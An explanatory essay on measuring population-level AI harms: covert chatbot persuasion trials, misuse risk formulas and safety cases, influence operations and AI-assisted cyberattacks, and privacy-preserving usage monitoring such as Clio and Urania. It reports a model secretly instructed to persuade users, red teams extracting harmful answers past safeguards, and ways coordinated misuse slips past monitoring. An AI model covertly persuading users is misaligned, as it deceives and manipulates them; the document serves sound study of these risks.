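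Studies of companion chatbots are either more favourable or inconclusive. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session for a week, but loneliness in the control group also fell over the week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with the companion chatbot Replika with people who played word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial lasted three weeks, included 183 people and found no overall effect on loneliness. With two equal arms and no adjustment for earlier loneliness, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is twelve times the effect of hidden persuasion in the field experiment.

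The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons: the same person before a session, word games, a single conversation, or people who chose to chat less. None is large enough to rule out a small average change that would matter across a population.

### Why trial results don't simply multiply

People choose what to discuss with a chatbot, and they seldom choose politics. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered it. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5 per cent of those conversations concerned elections or voting,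 and in about 0.01 per cent the user asked for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics are probably more interested in it than most, and their opinions tend to be harder to change.

Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations also doesn't give the total effect. In the field experiment, the third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded.

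Effects also fade, at rates that vary between studies. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 57 per cent of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. In the contest with debaters, about 14 per cent remained after five to ten months. Repeated use could make up for some of the fading. If a user had one persuasive conversation a month, each added the same amount, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect remained the next month, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. But Velez and colleagues surveyed people weekly and found no clear sign of build-up.

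How much the fading matters depends on how soon people act. A voter persuaded in March may have returned to their old opinion by November. But someone who reads a reassuring answer about a symptom decides that day whether to phone the doctor, so it matters little that the reassurance would have worn off in a month.

Opposite effects sometimes cancel out. In the field experiment, the hidden instructions had the AI model argue for basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters. Opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters moved 0.022 away from it, so in a group with equal numbers of each, the average opinion would have moved less than either side's did. Rival campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots might likewise leave an election result unchanged. Medical harms don't cancel this way, because one patient seeing a doctor needlessly early doesn't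 help another who goes too late.

Users also influence people who don't use the product. Bond and colleagues estimated that Facebook's reminder produced more additional votes among the friends of people who saw it than among those people themselves. A trial that measures only the effect on users misses part of the total effect. It may also understate the direct effect, because people in the control group have friends who received the message. Most persuasion experiments recruit strangers one at a time, so they cannot measure how far a chatbot's argument spreads when users repeat it to family and friends.

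The most serious difficulty arises when nearly everyone uses the same models. Rose noted that within Scotland, where all the tap water is soft, death rates from heart disease showed no relation to the softness of the water. A relation appeared only when researchers compared towns across Britain, some of which had hard water. He also said that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers studying individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* gives figures from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job level together explained only 7 per cent of the variation in who died of lung cancer, yet 95 per cent of those who died of it were smokers.

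Comparing heavy and light users of a model that everyone uses would similarly show who is most susceptible to it, but might miss the effect it has on all of them. Trials that compare two chatbots have the same weakness. The control group in the field experiment used a normal chatbot, so the result measures only the effect of the hidden instructions and leaves out any effect on people's opinions that both chatbots had.

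### Staggered releases and random encouragement

A model provider can create a temporary control group by releasing a new version in stages. It might give the version to a random half of its customers in January and the rest in March, then compare the two halves in February. The order has to be random, because customers who ask for early access differ from those who wait. Once everyone has the new version in March, there is no control group left, so the method finds only harms that appear within two months. It also can't detect a fault that both versions share, because it measures only the difference between them.

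Staging a release by customer rather than by user also makes the trial less precise. Users of the same pharmacy app resemble one another, perhaps because they live in the same region or belong to the same age group. As with correlated failures, the relevant factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here it is the factor by which the required sample grows, where m is the number of users per app and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two users of the same app. With 2,000 users per app and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is 3. A trial of the late appointments would then need 6 million people in each of its two arms, or 12 million in total, but the 5,000 apps have only 10 million users.

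Randomising users within each app would avoid this loss of precision. A provider that cannot tell end users apart would need the pharmacies to randomise them and to supply the outcomes. Population surveys could also provide some outcomes, but detecting a shift of 0.1 points would require a huge survey.

When it's impractical or unethical to keep people away from a product, researchers can randomly encourage some of them to use it, for instance by offering a free subscription. They then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they took it up, and divide:

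Effect on those whose use the offer changed = difference in outcome / difference in the share who used it

Velez and colleagues made this calculation for hidden persuasion. Assigning people to the persuasive version changed their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations on average and raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the first number by the second gives an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations on the people who had such a conversation because of their assignment. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Brief arguments slipped into other conversations also seem less persuasive.

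The calculation assumes that the encouragement affects people only through the product and doesn't lead anyone to use it less. The result does not measure the effect on people who would have used the product anyway, who may include the heaviest users.

Studies that randomize encouragement to use a model also need very large samples. If an offer raises use by 10 percentage points, and use shifts a decision by 0.1 points, the two groups differ by only 0.01 points. Detecting that difference would require about 390 million people in each arm. Even an offer that raised use as much as the assignment did in the field experiment would require about 15 million per arm.

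### How far fears of mass persuasion are justified

Many researchers think the danger to elections is overstated. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon argues that deeply held political views are hard to change, that persuasive messages compete for scarce attention, and that people find reasons to discount what they don't want to hear. He also compares current fears with earlier claims that personalised advertising could swing elections, which later research largely debunked. The chatbot experiments partly support him on personalisation. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about the user added only 0.43 points to their effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

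Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, since a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. They found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, and estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. But they judged conventional campaigns much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy advertising slots but cannot easily get millions of people to chat with its bot.

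Newer results have weakened the claim about acceptance. Chatbots are now more persuasive than advertisements in some experiments and champion debaters in others, and people will sign petitions and give money after talking to them. The claim about exposure has held up much better. In the eight-week field experiment, which is the most direct test of that claim, hidden persuasion moved opinions about a tenth as much as one open conversation.

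The field experiment also suggests that a company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing them. People with the persuasive version were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. More frequent or forceful arguments would be easier for users to notice, and for outsiders to detect by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. However, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

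The evidence favours the sceptics who doubt that a company could secretly change a nation's political opinions by changing a chatbot's instructions. It is less reassuring about advice that people ask for. Few users bring up basic income, but most people who open a pharmacy app have a question about their health and are exposed to any slant in the model's answers. The persuasion experiments all used models instructed to change someone's mind, so they did not test an accidental slant towards reassurance, which could persist through every conversation on the subject.

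Simon is more worried that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the news media will slowly erode trust in them. That would also be a population-level harm, and it would be hard to measure because people who never use a chatbot could lose trust too.

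## Misuse spread across many accounts and applications

Misuse is deliberate and may harm people who have never used an AI product, whereas a slant in a model's answers harms the people who read them, usually without anyone intending it. Misuse becomes a population-level risk in two ways. Many people with little skill may each get a little help, which increases the total harm, or one group may split a campaign into pieces that each look harmless.

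### Many people who each get a little help

A simple model of the harm multiplies four terms:

Expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose an AI model helps two groups defraud small businesses, one made up of 50 skilled crews and the other of 200,000 beginners. All the figures are invented.

| | Skilled crews | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 50 | 200,000 |
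| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of success without the model | 20% | 0.10% |
| Chance of success with the model | 60% | 0.15% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm without the model | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm with the model | $30 million | $150 million |
| Harm the model adds | $20 million | $50 million |

The crews' chance of success triples, while the beginners' rises by 0.05 percentage points. Together, the beginners still add two and a half times as much harm as the crews, although the average beginner succeeds at only one extra fraud every 400 years. If a beginner's fraud cost the victim less than $40,000, the crews would add more harm.

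A test of the model could easily miss the help it gives beginners. Detecting a rise in their success rate from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent would take about 78,000 attempts in each arm, according to the sample-size formula for persuasion trials.

A model can also change the other terms. If it made fraud so quick that beginners tried ten times a year instead of five, the expected harm they cause would be $300 million. For cyberattacks, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies much the same four terms to nine kinds of cyberattack. It breaks each attack into steps and estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance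 of success and the harm they cause. It then combines these uncertain estimates by simulation.

### Estimating the terms in a safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could estimate such terms for one AI assistant. Their hypothetical developer argues that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year. The case covers one route to large-scale harm and one kind of actor, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The risk is:

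R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, which combines the number of actors with the attempts each one makes, and D is the expected damage per success. p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how many people invest that long, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

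The developer asks experts on the threat to estimate a, D, the time people will invest, and their chance of success without the assistant. It then estimates how much the assistant would help without safeguards by testing its capabilities. Finally, it pays a "red team" to extract harmful answers from the assistant with its safeguards on, and records how long this takes.

The safeguards in this calculation slow misuse without making it impossible, and some people give up. Suppose that 1,000 people try each year, and that half quit after four weeks and half after twelve. Without the assistant, those who last twelve weeks have a 1 per cent chance of success and the others have none. An assistant without safeguards would give someone a 2 per cent chance after six weeks, but the red team needed six more weeks to get the necessary answers past the safeguards. With the safeguarded assistant, those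 who last twelve weeks therefore have a 2 per cent chance, and the others still have none. Expected successes rise from 5 to 10 per year, so the assistant adds five times D.

The red team may split a request into parts and assemble the answer from any number of conversations, so the test covers some misuse that is spread out. But Clymer and colleagues take the number of misuse attempts from expert opinion and assume that it stays the same from year to year. If the assistant makes attempts easier, more people will probably try, and the developer would have to allow for that in advance. The researchers call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

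They also assume that attempts are independent, but a trick that defeats the safeguards for any request could spread online and help everyone at once. To account for this, they simulate the sudden release of such a trick. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that can respond within one month has time to act. They acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

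The case also covers only one developer so, as with the robot makers, several sound cases could still add up to an unacceptable total.

### One campaign divided among many accounts

When one group splits its work across many accounts, it is hard to recognise that the pieces belong together. Suppose a campaign uses 20 accounts, and each asks only for edits to a couple of articles about a war. If 1 per cent of the provider's other million accounts make similar requests, the campaign's accounts are mixed in with about 10,000 innocent ones and make up only 0.2 per cent of that group. Reading the requests more carefully won't help, because journalists and students ask for the same thing. The provider has to connect the 20 accounts, for instance by clustering similar conversations, or get information from outside.

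A provider cannot make that connection from its own data if some of the accounts are with a competitor. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that investigators from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could normally learn about the other subscription from its own users' conversations. The invoices don't show that Politology split up its tasks to hide them.

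### The influence campaigns of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had disrupted two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Both combined ChatGPT with traditional tactics (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

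The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

OpenAI identified both campaigns and could see account activity that was hidden from readers of the propaganda. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) adds that this revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

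But OpenAI could not rely on the accounts alone, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. It checked one claim, about fake emails telling schools in Lima to hold events on Ukraine, by finding the resulting stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. Social media platforms supplied evidence about the Iranian campaign. For example, the Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes a supposed American freelancer whose Instagram account was based in Iran, according to Instagram's transparency information. In an earlier report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, OpenAI credited years of threat reporting by platforms and independent researchers with helping to make its investigations possible.

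A forged leak is suspicious by itself, so the Iranian articles are the better example of misuse that looks harmless when each request is seen alone. Editing an article and pitching it to a magazine are ordinary requests, and they became a campaign only because the same people were behind seven false names.

Neither campaign provides figures for the harm formula. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign 5 on a six-point scale, its highest rating so far, but the scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not how many people it persuades. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but that count gives little indication of how many it missed.

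Much of what made the campaigns effective also happened outside ChatGPT. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, quoted the OpenAI investigator Nimmo in 2024 as saying that AI helps such groups produce more but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution. The 2026 campaigns got their distribution from real editors and researchers. Those people couldn't see the prompts behind the published work, and OpenAI, which could, had to search for that work.

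### The rise in cyberattacks reported in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three of the agency's officials described a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), they cited incidents reported by victim organisations in several sectors. The attackers used software designed to test an organisation's defences by letting an AI model search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a provider's model without permission.

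Model providers would have had trouble noticing this rise, because they don't see requests to open-weight models that attackers run themselves. Requests made through an illegal reseller may reach the provider, but probably under the reseller's accounts and mixed with other customers' requests.

The attacks fit the pattern of small gains multiplied many times. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but that their tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run at scale. Security companies have found the same in their own investigations. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. One of its analysts told a conference about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in which the attacker chose the target and gave the model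 only rudimentary instructions. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a weakness.

The NCSC officials gave no number of attacks, so nobody can work out from their statement how much harm the rise has done. Their evidence also depends on victims noticing the attacks. This is fairly easy now because the tools try everything in quick succession and leave many traces, but the officials warned that future tools might be stealthier.

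Counts of attacks on victims may also lag behind events. On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts still had not seen one. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. These statements could all be true, since AI-assisted attacks could increase a lot before total attacks rise as fast as the number of patches. But they suggest that a national agency may need about two months to recognise a trend from victims' reports.

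Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security firms cannot keep up with the rise in attacks and cite AI as the cause, though not all firms agree. If a firm is turning victims away, its caseload will understate any further increase in attacks.

### Whether to count misuse at its target

Most misuse has a target, such as a bank, a hospital or a social media platform, and there is a good case for counting misuse at the targets. The target sees attacks whichever model the attacker used, including open-weight ones, and knows whether the attack succeeded and how much damage it did.

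In the fraud example, the beginners commit 1,000 successful frauds a year without the model and 1,500 with it. Even if only one victim in ten reported the crime, an agency collecting the reports would see them rise from 100 to 150 a year. A count of 100 would normally vary by only about 10 by chance, so the agency would notice the increase without any usage data. A provider with all the beginners' conversations would not know whether any of the frauds had succeeded.

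| Term in the formula | What the model provider can count | What targets can count |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Suspicious accounts on its own service | Little, as attackers are hard to tell apart |
| Attempts per actor | Requests, many of which lead to nothing | Total attempts that they detect, with any model |
| Chance of success | Very little | Successes as a share of detected attempts |
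| Damage | Very little | Most direct losses |

Someone has to combine the targets' counts to reveal a trend, because the 1,500 frauds might hit 1,500 different businesses, each of which would see only one crime. An agency such as the NCSC can combine the counts, but it would struggle to say how much of an increase was due to AI, or to which model, because victims rarely see the attacker's prompts. Some analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which also makes it harder to recognise the same group twice.

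Counting incidents at the target works best for harms that are frequent and survivable, such as fraud and most cyberattacks. It does not help with the large-scale harm in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, because the first success would already be a disaster. For such harms, the developer has to rely on tests of the model and on signs of preparation in its usage data. Estimates of attempts and success are also most uncertain for these harms.

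Targeted organisations can often do more than model providers to prevent the frequent kind of attack. The NCSC officials wrote that established security practice would stop nearly everything they had seen. Such practice protects an organisation whichever model the attacker uses, but if a provider closes an attacker's account, the attacker can switch to an open-weight model.

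## How model providers analyse usage without reading conversations

A model provider can compare conversations from thousands of accounts at once, but its staff could never read them all, and customers would object if they tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) lists several obstacles Anthropic faced: users share personal and business secrets, some conversations distress reviewers, millions of messages arrive every day, and publishing the results can help competitors. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a tool in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

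### From conversations to clusters

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in five stages. In one of the paper's examples, taken from a public dataset, a player of the online game Roblox asks why their crew would want to play ranked matches while the top crews are online.

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. The answers are called facets. For the Roblox player, the facet is a sentence about wanting reasons to play ranked matches against top crews. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
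2. Another model turns each of these sentences into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centres among them, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps.
3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It sees 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the description can bring out the difference. The Roblox question ended up in "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings".
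4. The larger model groups the clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still. The top heading for the Roblox question was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".
5. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can colour it by another facet, for instance to find topics that are growing quickly or that come up mostly in Japanese.

Because the clusters come from the conversations, analysts can discover uses that nobody thought to test for. They can also ask a multiple-choice question about every conversation and count the answers, which is more useful for the late appointments in the pharmacy example. The provider could ask whether each reply about a symptom told the user to see a doctor. Suppose 60 per cent of the old model's replies did. With 250,000 such conversations from each version, the provider could reliably detect a fall to 59.6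 per cent in the new one. It would know that the replies had become more reassuring, but not whether anyone had missed an appointment.

### Four layers of privacy protection

Even a description of a whole cluster could give away a secret if it were too specific. Clio has four safeguards against this:

- The instructions for summarising a conversation tell the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
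- Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The instructions for describing a cluster again tell the model to omit private information.
- Another model checks the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a single person or a small group, such as a business with 15 staff. They tested the safeguards on 5,000 conversations (a table in the paper gives 25,000 for this test). About 10 per cent of the original conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. An AI model made these judgements. In a test on 1,237 descriptions, about half with invented private details added, it had been right 98 per cent of the time.

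Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only the clusters and counts.

The pilot also brought a more demanding privacy test, in which researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the clusters and could not, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). They did work out that one cluster involved a particular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. In a separate test, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that a local copy of Clio can leak private data despite its layered protections.

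### How far to trust the clusters

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84 per cent. The researchers think this was partly because Claude was evasive when writing and summarising those conversations.

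People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96 per cent of them accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some of the topics in a long conversation. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, so a provider could afford to analyse far more than a small sample.

All these figures date from 2024 and reflect the models Clio used then. In its August 2026 guidance, Anthropic still relies on the 2024 accuracy tests but limits the conclusions they can support, noting that they covered only questions about a conversation's topic. Nobody had tested Clio's accuracy on questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, the questions that matter most for assessing harm.

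The guidance gives reasons to expect worse results on those questions. If a question asks what Claude did wrong, Claude will find something wrong in every conversation, however trivial. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour names that describe harmful behaviour. A cluster of legal guidance can then be named "uncredentialed legal advice", which may sound worse than most of the conversations in it. Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster sizes to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends using multiple-choice questions with a "nothing notable" option to make that estimate, and clusters to learn what the conversations in each category are like.

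Small changes in a question's wording can also make the results misleading, and nobody can check the results against the conversations. Anthropic had the outside groups first test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that the groups could read. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

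### Safety investigations

Anthropic's promise to users that Clio analyses only broad patterns, never an individual's behaviour, applies only to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A minimum cluster size would hide a campaign that used only a few accounts, and staff need to identify an account before they can ban it.

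Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. When staff examined the accounts, they found an automated network producing spam designed to rank highly in search results, and they removed the network. Clio also led them to accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission. Software that looks for repeated wording would have missed several of the schemes Clio found, because the requests had similar meanings but different wording.

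The spam network stood out because so many accounts made the same unusual request. The hypothetical campaign that used 20 accounts to edit articles about a war would be much harder to find this way, because Clio would probably put its requests in the same cluster as innocent ones. Analysts would need another clue, such as accounts created on the same day.

Clio can also reveal mistakes in a provider's other safeguards. The researchers compared Anthropic's automatic filters for harmful conversations with separate ratings by Claude of how worrying each conversation was. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A provider that used its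 filters to estimate how common misuse was would have badly underestimated some categories and badly overestimated others.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it may miss a single catastrophic request or a task that someone splits between different companies' models. Anthropic also does not disclose how it chooses k, the number of clusters, because disclosing it could help attackers work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. A safety case could cite the networks that Clio found as evidence that monitoring works, but it could not use a search that found nothing as evidence that no misuse occurred.

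### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on AI models following instructions, which Anthropic can test but not guarantee. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that a published result will be almost equally likely whether or not any particular conversation is in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

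Here x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one conversation, M is the method of analysis, and E is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, which can be zero. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including a conversation can make a result at most 10.5 per cent more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that conversation was in the dataset.

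A provider can publish a count with this guarantee by adding random noise, usually drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. Because one conversation changes the count by at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. For a cluster of 10,000 conversations, this is an error of 0.14 per cent, much smaller than the sampling variation of about 100 conversations. For a cluster of 5, the noise is nearly three times as large as the count, so the published figure could easily be 20 or −10.

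The noise also stays the same size however many conversations the provider analyses. If 1,000 out of a million conversations show some sign of harm, the published count will typically be off by about 14. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when a harm is spread thinly across a large population, which is the case that matters most here. It is unsuitable for misuse investigations, which have to identify particular accounts.

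Each additional statistic about the same conversations weakens the guarantee. To publish ten counts and keep the total ε at 0.1, the provider could give each count an ε of 0.01, but the noise on each would rise to about 141. It doesn't have to divide ε between clusters, because each conversation belongs to only one.

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy for Clio but found it hard to apply. Differential privacy usually adds random noise to numbers, and there is no simple way to do the same to the detailed written descriptions that Clio produces.

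### Google's Urania

Urania, a system by Liu and colleagues at Google, solved this problem by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the descriptions. Like Clio, it first summarises and embeds each conversation, but it then clusters them using a version of k-means that adds noise to the cluster centres. It also adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small.

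Urania samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and passes only the most common keywords to another model, which uses them to write the cluster's description. A name that appears in one conversation is very unlikely to reach the description, even if a model ignores its instructions. The total ε for the analysis is the sum of the values for the cluster centres, cluster sizes and keywords.

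Stricter privacy settings make Urania's results less detailed. On a public collection of chats, Urania's loosest setting produced about 3,700 clusters and recovered 72 per cent of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio. Its strictest setting produced only about 300 clusters and recovered 8 per cent of those topics. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4, which is far weaker protection than the 0.1 in the example above. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics were missing, so an analyst might not realise that a harmful one was among them. An AI judge nonetheless preferred Urania's descriptions to those from the copy of Clio in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, though it gave both very low marks when it scored them separately.

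Google has since used Urania on its own customers' data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. The researchers sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and counted 21 features, without looking at any user's images or prompts. They found that nearly 80 per cent of requests related to social media trends involved people. The ε could be this small partly because they drew a random sample. Any given conversation would probably not be in the sample, so it could have little effect on the result.

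The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a user with many conversations in the data. Someone with 50 would have an ε of up to 50 × 0.04 = 2, which means their presence could make a result about seven times as likely. Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an open problem.

Another drawback is that earlier work mostly looks at one attribute at a time, according to *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private systems including Urania. A provider might therefore learn what share of its conversations were about chest pain and what share contained reassurance, but not how often people with chest pain were reassured.

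### What providers have counted

Anthropic has used Clio since February 2025 for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude. The first edition started from about a million conversations over seven days and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Later editions added data from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used its programming agent, Claude Code.

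The Index can help supply an exposure denominator, although it doesn't measure harm. This denominator is the number of users, conversations or hours by which a count of incidents is divided to give a rate. If 50 people complain about Claude's tax advice, the provider needs to know whether Claude gave such advice 10,000 times or 10 million times.

Anthropic reports that over half of the conversations in the Stanford study involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. According to Sharma and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, by Chatterji and colleagues, also found that people rely on ChatGPT for help with decisions at work.

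Such studies can't always show how common misuse is. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which analyses 249,834 Claude conversations, notes that Anthropic first removed some that broke its usage policies. The removed conversations made up less than 5 per cent of the total, but a harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 could be removed from the data entirely with them.

Two companies have published rates for signs of serious trouble. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week, and The Decoder multiplied those rates by about 800 million weekly users. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude gives rates per conversation, and the table shows these multiplied by a round 100 million conversations.

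| Company | Sign | Rate | Multiplied by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people a week |
| OpenAI | Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | Under 0.1% of conversations | Under 100,000 per 100 million conversations |
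| Anthropic | Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.33% of conversations | About 330,000 per 100 million conversations |

These totals are easy to misuse. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* repeats Wired's figure of 2.4 million people, which adds the group with suicidal signs to the group with emotional attachment. OpenAI cautioned that the categories overlap, so this figure counts some people twice. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly total would also overcount, since many of the same people will show signs of distress in several weeks.

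OpenAI counted users in crisis whether or not ChatGPT had caused the crisis. Among 800 million users, many would be in crisis in any given week even if ChatGPT did not exist, and talking to it may have helped some of them. Any harm would come from how ChatGPT responds. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, the company reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. To find out whether this left users better off, OpenAI would still need a comparison group and information about what happened to users after their conversations.

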